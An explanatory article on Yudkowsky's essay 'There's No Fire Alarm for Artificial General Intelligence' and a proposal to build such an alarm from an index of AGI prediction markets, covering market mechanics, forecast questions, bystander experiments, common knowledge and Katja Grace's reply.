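# Yudkowsky's fire alarm for artificial general intelligence and the proposal to trigger it with an index of prediction markets

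## The essay, the proposal and how prediction markets work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though more precise definitions differ in ways that matter a good deal here. Some researchers fear that an AGI with the wrong goals could do irreversible harm, up to human extinction, and the field of AI safety has developed to prevent this. How urgent that research is depends partly on when AGI will arrive, which nobody knows.

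Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, helped to start the field and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on it. In October 2017 he published an essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", on MIRI's blog and on the discussion site LessWrong. He was arguing against a view he had met among people in AI, that safety work should wait because AGI is too far off for anyone to do anything useful yet.

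Yudkowsky thought this view was incomplete. If work should start later, something has to signal when to start, and the people who wanted to wait had not said what. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it right away, and anyone who preferred to wait should at least give a schedule of what to do and when to begin. He also drew on MIRI's early fundraising, where people who planned to donate "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later.

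Yudkowsky used "fire alarm" to mean a public signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger, even if the signal is weak evidence of that danger. He concluded that no event short of a running AGI will make it common knowledge that the time to act has come, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. In his view, people who wait for such an event will wait until it is too late to help much, so anyone who intends to work on the problem should start without one.

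The counter-proposal accepts most of this and treats the missing alarm as something to build. The plan is to pick a set of milestones on the way to AGI, each specific enough to check, and let people forecast when each will happen, preferably with money at stake. The forecasts would be combined into one public index, with an agreement in advance on what governments, laboratories or funders will do when it crosses a threshold. Several authors have each proposed part of this scheme, but there is no standard design. Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone did describe a fire alarm for AGI, the next person to try would describe a completely different one. Yet his essay also contains something close to a rationale for the index. He asked readers to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on the right policy for that situation. If acting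 would then feel easy, he argued, the reader's hesitation was never really about dates. An index with an agreed response is meant to create the situation he described.

### From a price to a probability

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on events. The simplest contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract on some AI milestone trades at 40 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to make 20 cents per contract on average. In general, someone who believes the probability is *p* and pays *c* dollars expects a profit of *p* − *c* dollars per contract, so buying looks attractive whenever *p* is higher than *c*.

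Buying raises the price, because the trader takes the cheapest offers first and the next sellers want 41 cents, then 42. The trader keeps buying until the price nears 60 cents or the money runs out. Someone who thinks the chance is only 25% pushes the price down by buying the opposite contract, a "No", which costs about 60 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The price settles where neither group wants to bet more. A price of 40 cents can then be read as a probability of about 40%, because a trader who believes that has no reason to buy either contract.

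A contract's price only approximates the probability that traders assign to an event. Traders with more money have more influence on it, exchanges may charge fees, and a payout that is years away, or that arrives when money no longer matters, is worth less than its face value today.

The probability shown on a prediction market can be the midpoint between the prices at which traders can buy and sell. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered contracts on the value of the AI company Anthropic at its stock market debut. The page showed a 65.5% chance that the valuation would fall between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion, but nobody could trade at 65.5 cents. A Yes cost 68.3 cents and a No cost 37.3 cents, so buying both cost $1.056, although the pair pays exactly $1. Buying a No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling a Yes at 62.7 cents, and 65.5 is the midpoint between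 62.7 and 68.3.

That 5.6-cent gap results from limited liquidity. Liquidity is the amount a trader can buy or sell without shifting the price much. A liquid market has many offers at similar prices, so even a large order barely moves the price. When liquidity is low, one person with a modest sum can move the displayed probability by several points. Correcting a wrong price also earns little then, because the trader runs out of people to trade with after a small profit.

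Markets on AGI itself have been very thin. In June 2026 Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* showed 504 traders, about $78,000 of total trading and roughly $9,100 of liquidity for Polymarket's contract on that question. A month later Fortune put Kalshi and Polymarket bets on football's World Cup at $5.7 billion, some seventy thousand times the AGI contract's total. Traders seem happy to bet on AI when the answer comes soon, so indifference to the subject doesn't explain the difference. In late 2025 The Information reported nearly $10 million of bets in connection with OpenAI's latest model.

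### Who decides what happened

Every contract needs a resolution, which is a decision based on written criteria about whether the event happened. The criteria state what counts as the event, the deadline, and what evidence will be used to decide. Although they are easy to skip, they determine what the price means.

Kalshi's question on AGI has unusually explicit rules, which the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare reproduces in *When will any company achieve AGI?*. A company must officially announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, in those terms. A claim to an "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system does not count. The evidence can come from the company, from filings with the US securities regulator or from a list of news organisations. The same rules forbid anyone with material non-public information from trading, and The Information described companies scrambling to stop employees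 from betting on what they know from work. If an engineer has just watched a decisive experiment succeed, the exchange therefore wants to keep them out of the market, and their employer probably does too.

Looser criteria can get closer to what people care about, but they leave traders betting partly on how the judge will decide. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve on whether industry experts agreed that it had happened, and one would-be trader refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased. Precise criteria avoid this problem but may measure something narrower than AGI.

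### Exchanges, play money and forecasting platforms

The sites that host these questions work in three different ways. The Information named Kalshi and Polymarket as the two biggest prediction markets, and both take real money. Kalshi is a regulated American exchange. Its *Member Agreement* describes it as a contract market designated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket directs US customers to a separate site.

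Manifold uses play money. New users receive a starting balance, and prices move as they would on a real exchange, but a trader who is badly wrong loses only reputation and the ability to make further bets.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a market. Users enter a probability or, for a question about timing, a spread of probability over possible dates. The site pools the entries into a community estimate and later scores users' accuracy. Users do not buy contracts, so their money is not tied up for years while a question about 2035 stays open, which is an advantage for forecasting distant events. But a user who is sure that the crowd is wrong cannot bet more to move the estimate further, and has no financial reason to look for such errors. An index that combines Metaculus forecasts with prices from a market such as Kalshi has to allow for the different ways they are produced.

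### What the AGI questions ask

Three questions, with the latest readings available for each, give an idea of the range.

- Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* stood at 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters. It asks for a single software system that meets several criteria. One is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to expose it as a machine. Another is a robotics task, assembling a scale-model car from instructions.
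- Kalshi's question on an announcement by any company stood at 64% for before 2029, 71% for before 2030 and 73% for before 2031, in June 2026.
- Manifold's *AGI When?* asks for the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, with no robotics. Its expected year in May 2026 was 2046.

The Manifold market sets an easier technical test than the Metaculus question, but its date is sixteen years later. Part of the gap must come from the market itself, because Manifold's *AGI When?* showed 2036 in March 2026, and a ten-year jump in about two months is hard to attribute to news about AI.

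Kalshi's contract is about what companies will say. A firm could announce AGI for publicity with a system that few experts would accept, or could build AGI and avoid the term for legal reasons. The prices are also odd. They implied a 36% chance of no announcement before 2029, but only a 9% chance of one in 2029 or 2030. So if no company had announced AGI by the end of 2028, the implied chance of an announcement by the end of 2030 was 9 in 36, or 25%. That would be strange if traders were forecasting a technology that is steadily approaching. It makes more sense if they were forecasting corporate marketing, or if few people trade the later dates. The price also depends on which companies count. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of Kalshi's contract on OpenAI alone, showed 44% for before 2030 in April 2026.

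The clearest evidence that forecasts depend on definitions comes from Metaculus, which has asked much the same crowd about two versions of general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets a lower bar than the question above. In late October 2025, the community estimate was October 2027 for the weaker system and June 2033 for the stricter one, a difference of more than five and a half years. The range for the stricter system ran from October 2028 to June 2045. A third Metaculus question asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would appear, and the estimate was 32.8 months. Adding that to October 2027 puts superintelligence in mid-2030, about three years before "general AI". Central estimates from separate questions can't strictly be added together, and only 332 people had answered the third. Still, anyone building an index from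 such questions would have to consider that the forecasts may be inconsistent with each other.

Even the weaker bar has odd requirements. A trader on Manifold's "weak AGI" market bet against it because one unified system had to do everything, including handle *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game. A laboratory might have AI far more capable than the question was meant to detect, but never have trained it on that game.

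Forecasts also disagree when the definition is the same. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stricter Metaculus criteria word for word, but its expected year was 2036 in April 2026, while Metaculus showed 2030 in December 2026. Part of the gap arises because Manifold reports an average over years running up to 2100, which a small chance of a very late arrival can raise considerably, whereas Metaculus reports a median, the date with half the probability on each side. The readings are also eight months apart, and the Manifold copy had just 23 traders.

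Other question writers have tried to define AGI directly. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a set of Manifold markets that define it as AI able in theory to perform any intellectual task a human can. The post describes these criteria as rather subjective but closer to a real definition than the Metaculus tests. Real-money sites tend instead towards questions about events that a press release can settle. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether Polymarket and Kalshi have the right questions at all. His examples of what people actually disagree about were whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned.

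As of December 2026, forecasters still disagree about how close AI is to a turning point. On 10 November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures published an update whose title places the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, in 2027. Metaculus lists that update among the factors relevant to its general AI question. In early December, the community estimate for that question was a date more than three years away.

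## What a fire alarm does, and whether societies need one

Yudkowsky based his idea of a fire alarm on a psychology experiment from 1968. He took the experiment to show that people can have good evidence of danger and still do nothing until a public signal makes it acceptable to react. If he is right, better forecasts of AGI would not be enough to make people prepare for it.

### The smoke experiment

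The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley invited male students at Columbia University to fill out a survey, as Gizmodo's *Watch People Try To Act Cool In A Room Filling With Smoke* recounts. They left the students in a room with questionnaires, and within a minute smoke started pouring from a vent in the wall. Latané and Darley watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would come out and report it. The percentages below also appear in *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky.

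| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| Three students, none of them in on the experiment | 8 | 38% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |

Students who were alone failed to report the smoke 25% of the time. If three students had each acted as they would have alone, the chance of nobody reporting it would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. At least one student would then have reported it in over 98% of the groups, but this happened in only 38%. Only one of the 24 students in these groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

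The result with the actors is less surprising, because two people calmly ignoring smoke is some evidence that it's harmless. In the groups of three real students, nobody knew anything that the others didn't. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately worries but takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. The students try to look calm while they check the others' reactions, so everyone sees calm faces.

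Yudkowsky also thought that people who hesitate when they see smoke believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really afraid of looking foolish. He based this on how people respond to fire alarms. He considered an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because he couldn't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding that there was a fire. If people hesitated because a fire seemed unlikely, they should hesitate even more at an alarm. But in his experience they walk out without any awkwardness, because they know everyone else heard it too.

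The students who had stayed put gave a different account, saying they hadn't thought there was a fire. Many had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that calm companions change how people interpret the smoke, without necessarily making them hide any fear. If people have likewise sincerely concluded that AI poses no danger, credible information from an index of forecasts might change their minds. If they see the danger but are embarrassed to mention it, they also need to know that other people have seen the same information.

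### Later research on bystanders

Psychologists call the wider pattern the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help or intervene when others are present. Yudkowsky wrote that he had read several replications and variations of the smoke study, and that the effect was blatant. The main review, a meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, supported the effect overall. It pooled 105 independent effect sizes, according to *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*.

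Danger seems to weaken the bystander effect. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* describes the meta-analysis as finding a smaller effect when people saw the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the risk of stepping in was physical. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further and says that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. By either account, bystanders respond better when the emergency is obvious. Yudkowsky's argument could still hold, because smoke from a vent is ambiguous and most people see progress in AI as ambiguous too.

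The same article cites a study of security-camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten violent public incidents. This finding is compatible with a bystander effect, because someone in a crowd may be likely to help even when each person is unlikely to. If each of ten bystanders independently had only a 20% chance of intervening, at least one would do so 89% of the time. The smoke result is more troubling than a bystander effect of that kind, because the group as a whole was less likely to report the smoke than one person alone.

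Other results are mixed. One experiment in *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency* found that the number of bystanders had no detectable effect on reaction times, but it had only about thirty participants and could easily have missed one. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports that people were less willing to call for help or fetch a defibrillator when others were present, and less willing to help when they noticed someone more competent nearby. Similarly, the public could leave worrying about AGI to AI researchers.

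The evidence about embarrassment is mixed too. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* found that people who had drunk alcohol helped faster when others were present, as one would expect if sober people hold back for fear of how they look. But Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, found a strong bystander effect among subjects who sat alone and overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% reported it before it ended, against 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. Since the subjects had no calm faces to misread and no audience to embarrass them, the natural explanation is diffusion of responsibility, where each person leaves the job to the others, and a public alarm would not obviously prevent that.

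### What common knowledge adds

A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a manager emails ten employees separately, all ten may know the news, but none can tell who else does. If the manager announces it at a meeting, they can also see one another hearing it. According to LessWrong's *Common Knowledge*, people can act on such information, trusting that others are coordinating around it too.

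Nobody can think through the endless list of levels in common knowledge. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis dealt with this by looking at the event that creates the knowledge. An announcement gives everyone in the room a reason to believe the news and a reason to believe that everyone else has that reason. The further levels follow from there, whether or not anyone works them out. *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) is more sceptical. In its example, pedestrians watching a street carnival know it is there, and each knows that they all know, but the sequence may stop after a few steps. In practice, people who speak of common knowledge may mean only those first few steps.

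The political scientist Michael Chwe applied the idea to public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argued that a ceremony both transmits a message and lets each person who attends see that the others are receiving it. He used the same reasoning to explain why companies advertise products during the Super Bowl that people want only if others buy them too. The book reached a wider audience when Mark Zuckerberg picked it for his book club, which prompted Farrell's article *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015).

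### A weak public signal against a strong private one

A small game shows how this could matter more than the strength of the evidence. Suppose ten researchers at an AI company are each deciding whether to call for a halt to a project. Management will listen only if at least six speak up. Each researcher's payoff depends on how many others speak up and on whether the project is dangerous.

| A researcher's choice | Project is dangerous | Project is safe |
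|---|---|---|
| Speak up, along with at least five others | +10 | −1 |
| Speak up, along with fewer than five others | −5 | −5 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

The −1 is wasted effort and the −5 is the cost of looking foolish. As in Yudkowsky's account, embarrassment is the larger worry.

Suppose first that a researcher has privately seen a test result that makes danger 60% likely. Speaking up has an average payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 if at least five colleagues join in, and −5 if fewer do. If *q* is the chance that at least five join in, the expected payoff is 5.6*q* − 5(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 47%. Now suppose the researcher thinks that each of the nine colleagues has an independent 40% chance of having seen the same result, and that colleagues who haven't seen it will say nothing. Even if everyone who saw it speaks up, the chance that at least five colleagues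 join in is about 27%, so the researcher keeps quiet. Even if all ten have seen the result, they will all keep quiet for the same reason.

If the test result is replaced by an alarm that rings through the whole building and indicates only a 20% chance of danger, speaking up with enough company is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. That is much less than 5.6, but everyone heard the alarm and knows that the others heard it. If the researchers have agreed beforehand to speak up when it rings, each can be almost sure that the others will, and so each expects to gain by speaking up. All ten then do so, although none of them spoke up after the test result, which was a stronger sign of danger.

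The prior agreement matters a great deal here. With so little to gain, each researcher has to be at least 81% sure that enough others will join in, a higher threshold than with the private test result. If they all expect one another to ignore the alarm, each is right to ignore it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made much the same point, noting that schools drill children to leave when they hear an alarm and that people would need similar training to respond to an arbitrary AI milestone.

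The game also shows why the definition of common knowledge has no last step. Suppose all ten researchers saw the test result, and each has found out that the other nine did, but each thinks the others haven't found this out. Each then expects the others to reason as before and stay silent, and so stays silent too. Another layer of private discovery doesn't help, because someone in the chain of reasoning always expects silence. Real people seldom reason that far, so a few frank conversations might be enough. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, study two ways people might recognise common knowledge: through step-by-step reasoning about other minds and through the conspicuousness of an event.

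Common knowledge can also make things worse when one volunteer is enough. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which over 2,000 people imagined running market stalls for $1 a day, in groups of two or five. Sometimes the manager needed help from one merchant. Whoever helped lost half a day's earnings, and if nobody helped, everyone was fined the full dollar. If all the merchants know about the request and choose independently, each is indifferent between helping and waiting when there is a 50% chance that someone else will help. In a pair, each merchant then helps half the time, and nobody helps 25% of the time. In a group of five, each helps only 16% of the time, and nobody helps 42% of the time. In the experiment, participants showed the bystander effect when the need for help was common knowledge. An alarm about AGI would therefore suit actions that need many people at once, such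 as a joint pause, better than actions that each listener can leave to someone else.

### Smoke, alarms and warning shots

In this analogy, smoke is any evidence of danger that people have to interpret for themselves, such as an impressive new AI model or a worrying experiment. An alarm is a signal whose meaning people have agreed on in advance, so they can respond to it without having to defend a personal judgement.

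A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident that falls short of catastrophe. It may be strong evidence and very public, but it comes with no agreed response, so people still have to argue about what caused it, whether it will happen again and what to do. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an "AI Chernobyl", a disastrous accident involving AI, might immediately change public attitudes. That would be a warning shot. A prediction market price is at first just evidence, like smoke, and would become an alarm only if people had agreed what to do at a given price.

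### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who has helped run large surveys of AI experts, published a reply called "Beyond fire alarms" in September 2021. Grace (2021) agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and tentatively granted that shame about looking afraid makes people less cautious. But she rejected his account of what alarms do, and thought that hardly anything works that way, including fire alarms.

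Grace first cited a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm is ringing. A woman on her own jumps up to investigate, while people sitting with calm actors stay where they are. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told Grace that the participants were genuine but that his team never wrote up the results. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. Grace also cited the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. She quoted the evacuation expert Ed Galea, who said that diners who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarm.

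These cases are anecdotal. The film omits the most interesting condition, three real participants together, and Grace wasn't sure how well the evidence supports the usual explanation of the Woolworths deaths. But the cases do show that people sometimes ignore alarms, which is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's theory. If everyone knows that alarms sometimes fail to make people leave, then hearing one can't make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

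Grace then asked what an alarm could make common knowledge. Her best candidate was that it is now correct to leave, though that raises the question of how everyone came to agree on it. She ruled out the fact that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one, and a specific low probability of fire, because nobody knows what probability an alarm indicates.

She thought it more likely that alarms work through a mixture of ordinary mechanisms:

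- An alarm is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's personal judgement. Grace would feel reasonable checking the house because an alarm went off, and a little foolish doing so because she thought she smelled smoke.
- Someone in authority has decided that people must leave, so staying means a conflict with the university police or the fire brigade.
- People may have committed themselves earlier, when it didn't look fearful, by saying that they would go if the alarm rang.
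- The noise is unbearable, which gives even fearless people a reason to go outside.
- Alarms wake people who are asleep or alert people in another part of the building. Grace guessed that this accounts for much of their value.

The last item weakens Yudkowsky's comparison between alarms and smoke. An alarm may add little evidence for someone who has already seen smoke, but it is the only evidence for someone asleep upstairs. Most of these mechanisms also work gradually. A survey result or a startling demonstration can make it slightly easier for one person to voice concern, without everyone changing their minds at once.

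### How societies respond without an alarm

Grace's alternative to the alarm is gradual escalation. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person thinks it might be smoke, a third goes to look, and the group's concern rises or falls with each exchange. Embarrassment slows this down, and people often hide their worry in a joke. Grace was once with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard an extremely loud bang. The group joked about bombs and changed the subject, but she kept worrying and quietly searched for news on her phone. She thought a more serious answer to the first joke could have made the group more concerned instead.

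She looked for alarms in the history of several other risks and found few:

- **Ozone depletion:** In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong scientific support for the theory that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and national bans seem to have followed. But a smaller group of people must already have been worried enough to investigate.
- **Recombinant DNA:** Concern about splicing genes between organisms began with a few scientists and grew until the Asilomar conference on the subject, and other scientists opposed them to the end.
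- **Climate change:** Different people have called many different things the alarm, from Californian wildfires to the speeches of Greta Thunberg, and the public still disagrees.
- **Covid:** Concern rose and fell in waves, with people judging one another for too much caution and for too little.
- **Nuclear weapons:** The bombing of Hiroshima was about as public as an event can be. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.
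- **AI:** There had been no alarm, yet the median machine learning researcher in a survey she helped to run gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

Grace admitted that she was not good at thinking of examples, and for ozone she relied on a quick look at Wikipedia. Her list supports the claim that people become concerned about risks on ambiguous evidence and without a single decisive moment, but it is much weaker support for the idea that they do so in time. The AI example is also less clear than she made it sound because, as one commenter pointed out, giving a 5% chance of extinction is different from agreeing that the risk is serious.

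She also noticed that many people aren't ashamed of their fears in public life and announce them loudly on thin evidence, which the smoke experiment leaves out. She guessed that the first person to leave the building makes it easier for the second, and that those outside gradually become a group with its own loyalties and some disdain for the people still inside. Being worried then marks someone as a member of that group, and its members encourage one another. A campaigner who thinks embarrassment is keeping the whole public from acting may already have a movement that others can join fairly comfortably.

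Grace also questioned whether groups in these experiments are biased. A person with three sources of doubtful evidence may be right to do less than a person with one. Perhaps people overreact when alone, and being with others corrects this. She also suspected that embarrassment about fear is only part of a broader reluctance to stand out. Walking out of a room can look like a bid to lead the group, or a claim that everyone else is wrong. She called people "groupstruck" if being observed hampers them in any of these ways. She still guessed that, overall, social pressure discourages caution somewhat more than it encourages it.

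### Remedies, including a built alarm

Yudkowsky concluded that people who mean to work on AGI safety should start without waiting for an alarm. Grace thought that the lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act. She advised people to judge the evidence as well as they can, and then adjust for the likelihood that they and everyone around them lean towards doing too little.

She listed sixteen ways to weaken the social pressure. Individuals can voice a worry first, respond kindly to other people's worries, specify in advance what would prompt them to act, or raise a subject with one friend before trying a larger group. Organisers can split an audience into small rooms, where it takes fewer people to establish that a fear isn't embarrassing. Other methods include producing survey results that people can cite, strengthening the empirical case, reframing the issue, and shifting the range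 of respectable opinion. She also mentioned giving people other reasons to take part, such as prestige or good parties, and letting an issue become political, though that could make it harder to win everyone over.

Several of her remedies rely on authority. A university official who writes an evacuation rule months ahead doesn't look frightened, and neither do the students who later obey it. An AI company could similarly appoint a "fire warden" who watches the safety analysis of its projects and can stop a project.

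Her last remedy was to build an alarm. Buildings have fire alarms because someone designed a detector, connected it to a siren and taught people what the noise means, and nobody had done this for AI. She suggested choosing measurable benchmarks before social pressures set in, getting authoritative agreement on what they mean and which precautions to take, and publicising how far away they are. She said the measure of risk needn't be accurate, as long as people generally accept it as a call for specific parties to take specific actions. This is close to an index with triggers, except that she didn't propose using a market.

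### What survives of each argument

A commenter on Grace's post thought she had missed the important half of the problem, which is whether people coordinate well ahead of a danger without an alarm. The commenter saw little evidence that they do, and cited Covid, the Challenger space shuttle disaster, Chernobyl and continuing global warming. Yudkowsky would presumably agree that alarms rarely occur in nature. Mechanisms that create common knowledge take substantial resources to set up, so they will be missing wherever nobody has provided them.

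These are real failures, but it isn't clear that an alarm would have prevented them. Covid had an alarm. The World Health Organization declared an international public health emergency, its highest formal alert at the time, on 30 January 2020, but many governments took their main measures only in March. The declaration was public and came from the body responsible for making it, but it did not oblige governments to take specific measures by a set date, and few had rehearsed a response. This fits the game above, in which an alarm works only if each person can count on the others to react.

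Grace seems to be right about how fire alarms work. Common knowledge may play some part, but drills, authority and plain information probably matter more. Yudkowsky bases his argument on alarms being weak evidence of fire, but he ignores everyone who hasn't seen the smoke. Grace is also right that people can become more concerned gradually, so even without an alarm they can act before AGI arrives.

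Yudkowsky's worry about timing holds up better. Nothing ties the pace of gradual escalation to that of AI research. A slowly worsening problem such as ozone depletion leaves room for years of argument, but AGI may not. In a footnote, Grace wrote that she expects the coordinated moment to act on AI to come later than she would choose, and suspects it will be too late.

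## Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AGI, and what has happened since

Most of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is about how badly people judge when a new technology will arrive. He gave five reasons not to wait until AGI looks close, then argued that no achievement along the way would settle the question for everyone. His argument can now be tested against nine years of AI progress.

### Five reasons not to wait

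The simplest reason is that a distant danger can still call for work today, as with the alien ship due in thirty years. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. If making AGI safe needs forty years of research and AGI arrives in thirty, researchers are already ten years late. One reader of the essay said that serious effort now would be justified even if AGI were guaranteed to be a century away, because fifty years didn't look long enough to work out how to give an AI the right values.

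The usual objection is that early work goes to waste, because researchers in 2017 had to guess what AGI would be made of, whereas astronomers could at least look at the ship. Early work has had mixed results since then. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences, and companies later used it to turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions. MIRI's mathematical research has had much less influence on AI training, and MIRI now puts most of its effort into public advocacy.

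Yudkowsky next cited inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he ran the first one in December 1942.

Both stories have a basis, but Yudkowsky told them more neatly than the evidence allows. Wright's remark comes from a 1908 speech in Paris, where it worked as a joke at his own expense. He was recalling a disappointing season of glider tests, so he may have been venting more than forecasting, and the brothers were testing wings in a wind tunnel within months of that season. Someone else inferred Fermi's 90% from an estimate of ten per cent. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per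 cent. Fermi's doubt was about whether splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, and experiments answered that within a couple of months. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had once put net power from fission fifty years off, but admitted he had lost the citation.

The history of fission also counts against Yudkowsky's argument. Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In August 1939, more than three years before the Chicago experiment, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and Roosevelt set up a committee. The committee moved slowly, but a government had responded to a speculative danger without any alarm. Yudkowsky would answer that outsiders had no way to tell Szilard from the many enthusiasts who had been wrong.

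Yudkowsky claimed that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is useless as a guide. He didn't claim that "fifty years" usually means two, and two anecdotes can't show how often experts err, or in which direction. Some famous predictions about AI were too early, such as Herbert Simon's in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

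Yudkowsky also used the Chicago reactor as an example of hidden knowledge. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, but most people judge it by what they know themselves. By late 1942 Fermi could see exactly how to build the reactor, while a physicist elsewhere could still have thought it was decades away. One reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, accepted this argument but thought it wasn't probabilistic enough, because if nobody outside the laboratories sees any sign of AGI, that is at least weak evidence that no laboratory has it.

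Something like this happened in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and several forecasters moved their dates closer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sharply criticised them for not making much of that change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. Knowledge did take time to spread from the leading edge, as Yudkowsky expected, but the companies weren't hiding it. Yudkowsky had also thought there was a significant chance that few signs would be visible outside a secret project until the end. However, AI companies have disclosed far more about their work than the Manhattan Project did.

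Another reason is that people judge how hard future work will be by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural network result has to be before one graduate student can match it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. An engineer who finds everything hard today has therefore learned little about what will be hard in five years. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists split atoms by laboriously bombarding them with particles.

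Better tools speed up the jobs that tools can do, though, and AGI may need something else. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the current version of this objection in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He expects "lossy self-improvement", with much smaller returns than the explosive progress that many people at the leading companies expect when AI takes over AI research. He argues that people still have to run the organisations and divide up the computers, and that models that are superhuman at mathematics and software remain weak at intuition and creativity.

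Fifth, Yudkowsky thought that confident long timelines were not based on any model of progress. He had once listened to a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. The panel went silent, and eventually two people offered tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that seems to take common sense to resolve, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The best programs at the time scored 50 to 60%.

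The silence is significant, but it can still be reasonable to forecast that AGI is far off. Suppose AGI requires ten separate advances, each with an even chance of arriving within two years. An expert could not confidently rule out any one of them in that time. Yet if the ten are independent, the chance of getting them all in two years is about one in a thousand, so the expert can be confident that AGI is further away than that. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because one general method, the large language model, later succeeded at many tasks that had looked separate.

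Yudkowsky's other evidence was a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. Some of the researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and together gave a 50% chance of that within 44 years. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and together gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Occupations are made of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

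Yudkowsky took the 77-year gap to mean that respondents were giving whatever answer sounded respectable. A reader offered another explanation in the comments. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when a job they expected to last especially long would be. To be consistent, they had to give an even later date for "all occupations". The reader agreed that nobody had thought hard before answering, but the gap is evidence that the order of the questions affected the answers, and much weaker evidence of social pressure to sound sober.

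### Why a single milestone stays arguable

Yudkowsky thought that no achievement could correct everyone at once, because of a selection effect. Suppose researchers name five feats and estimate that each needs twenty years of progress, but any estimate may be off by up to fifteen years either way. The first feat achieved will probably be one that needed far less than twenty years. Achieving it shows that this feat was easier than it looked, but is little evidence about the other four.

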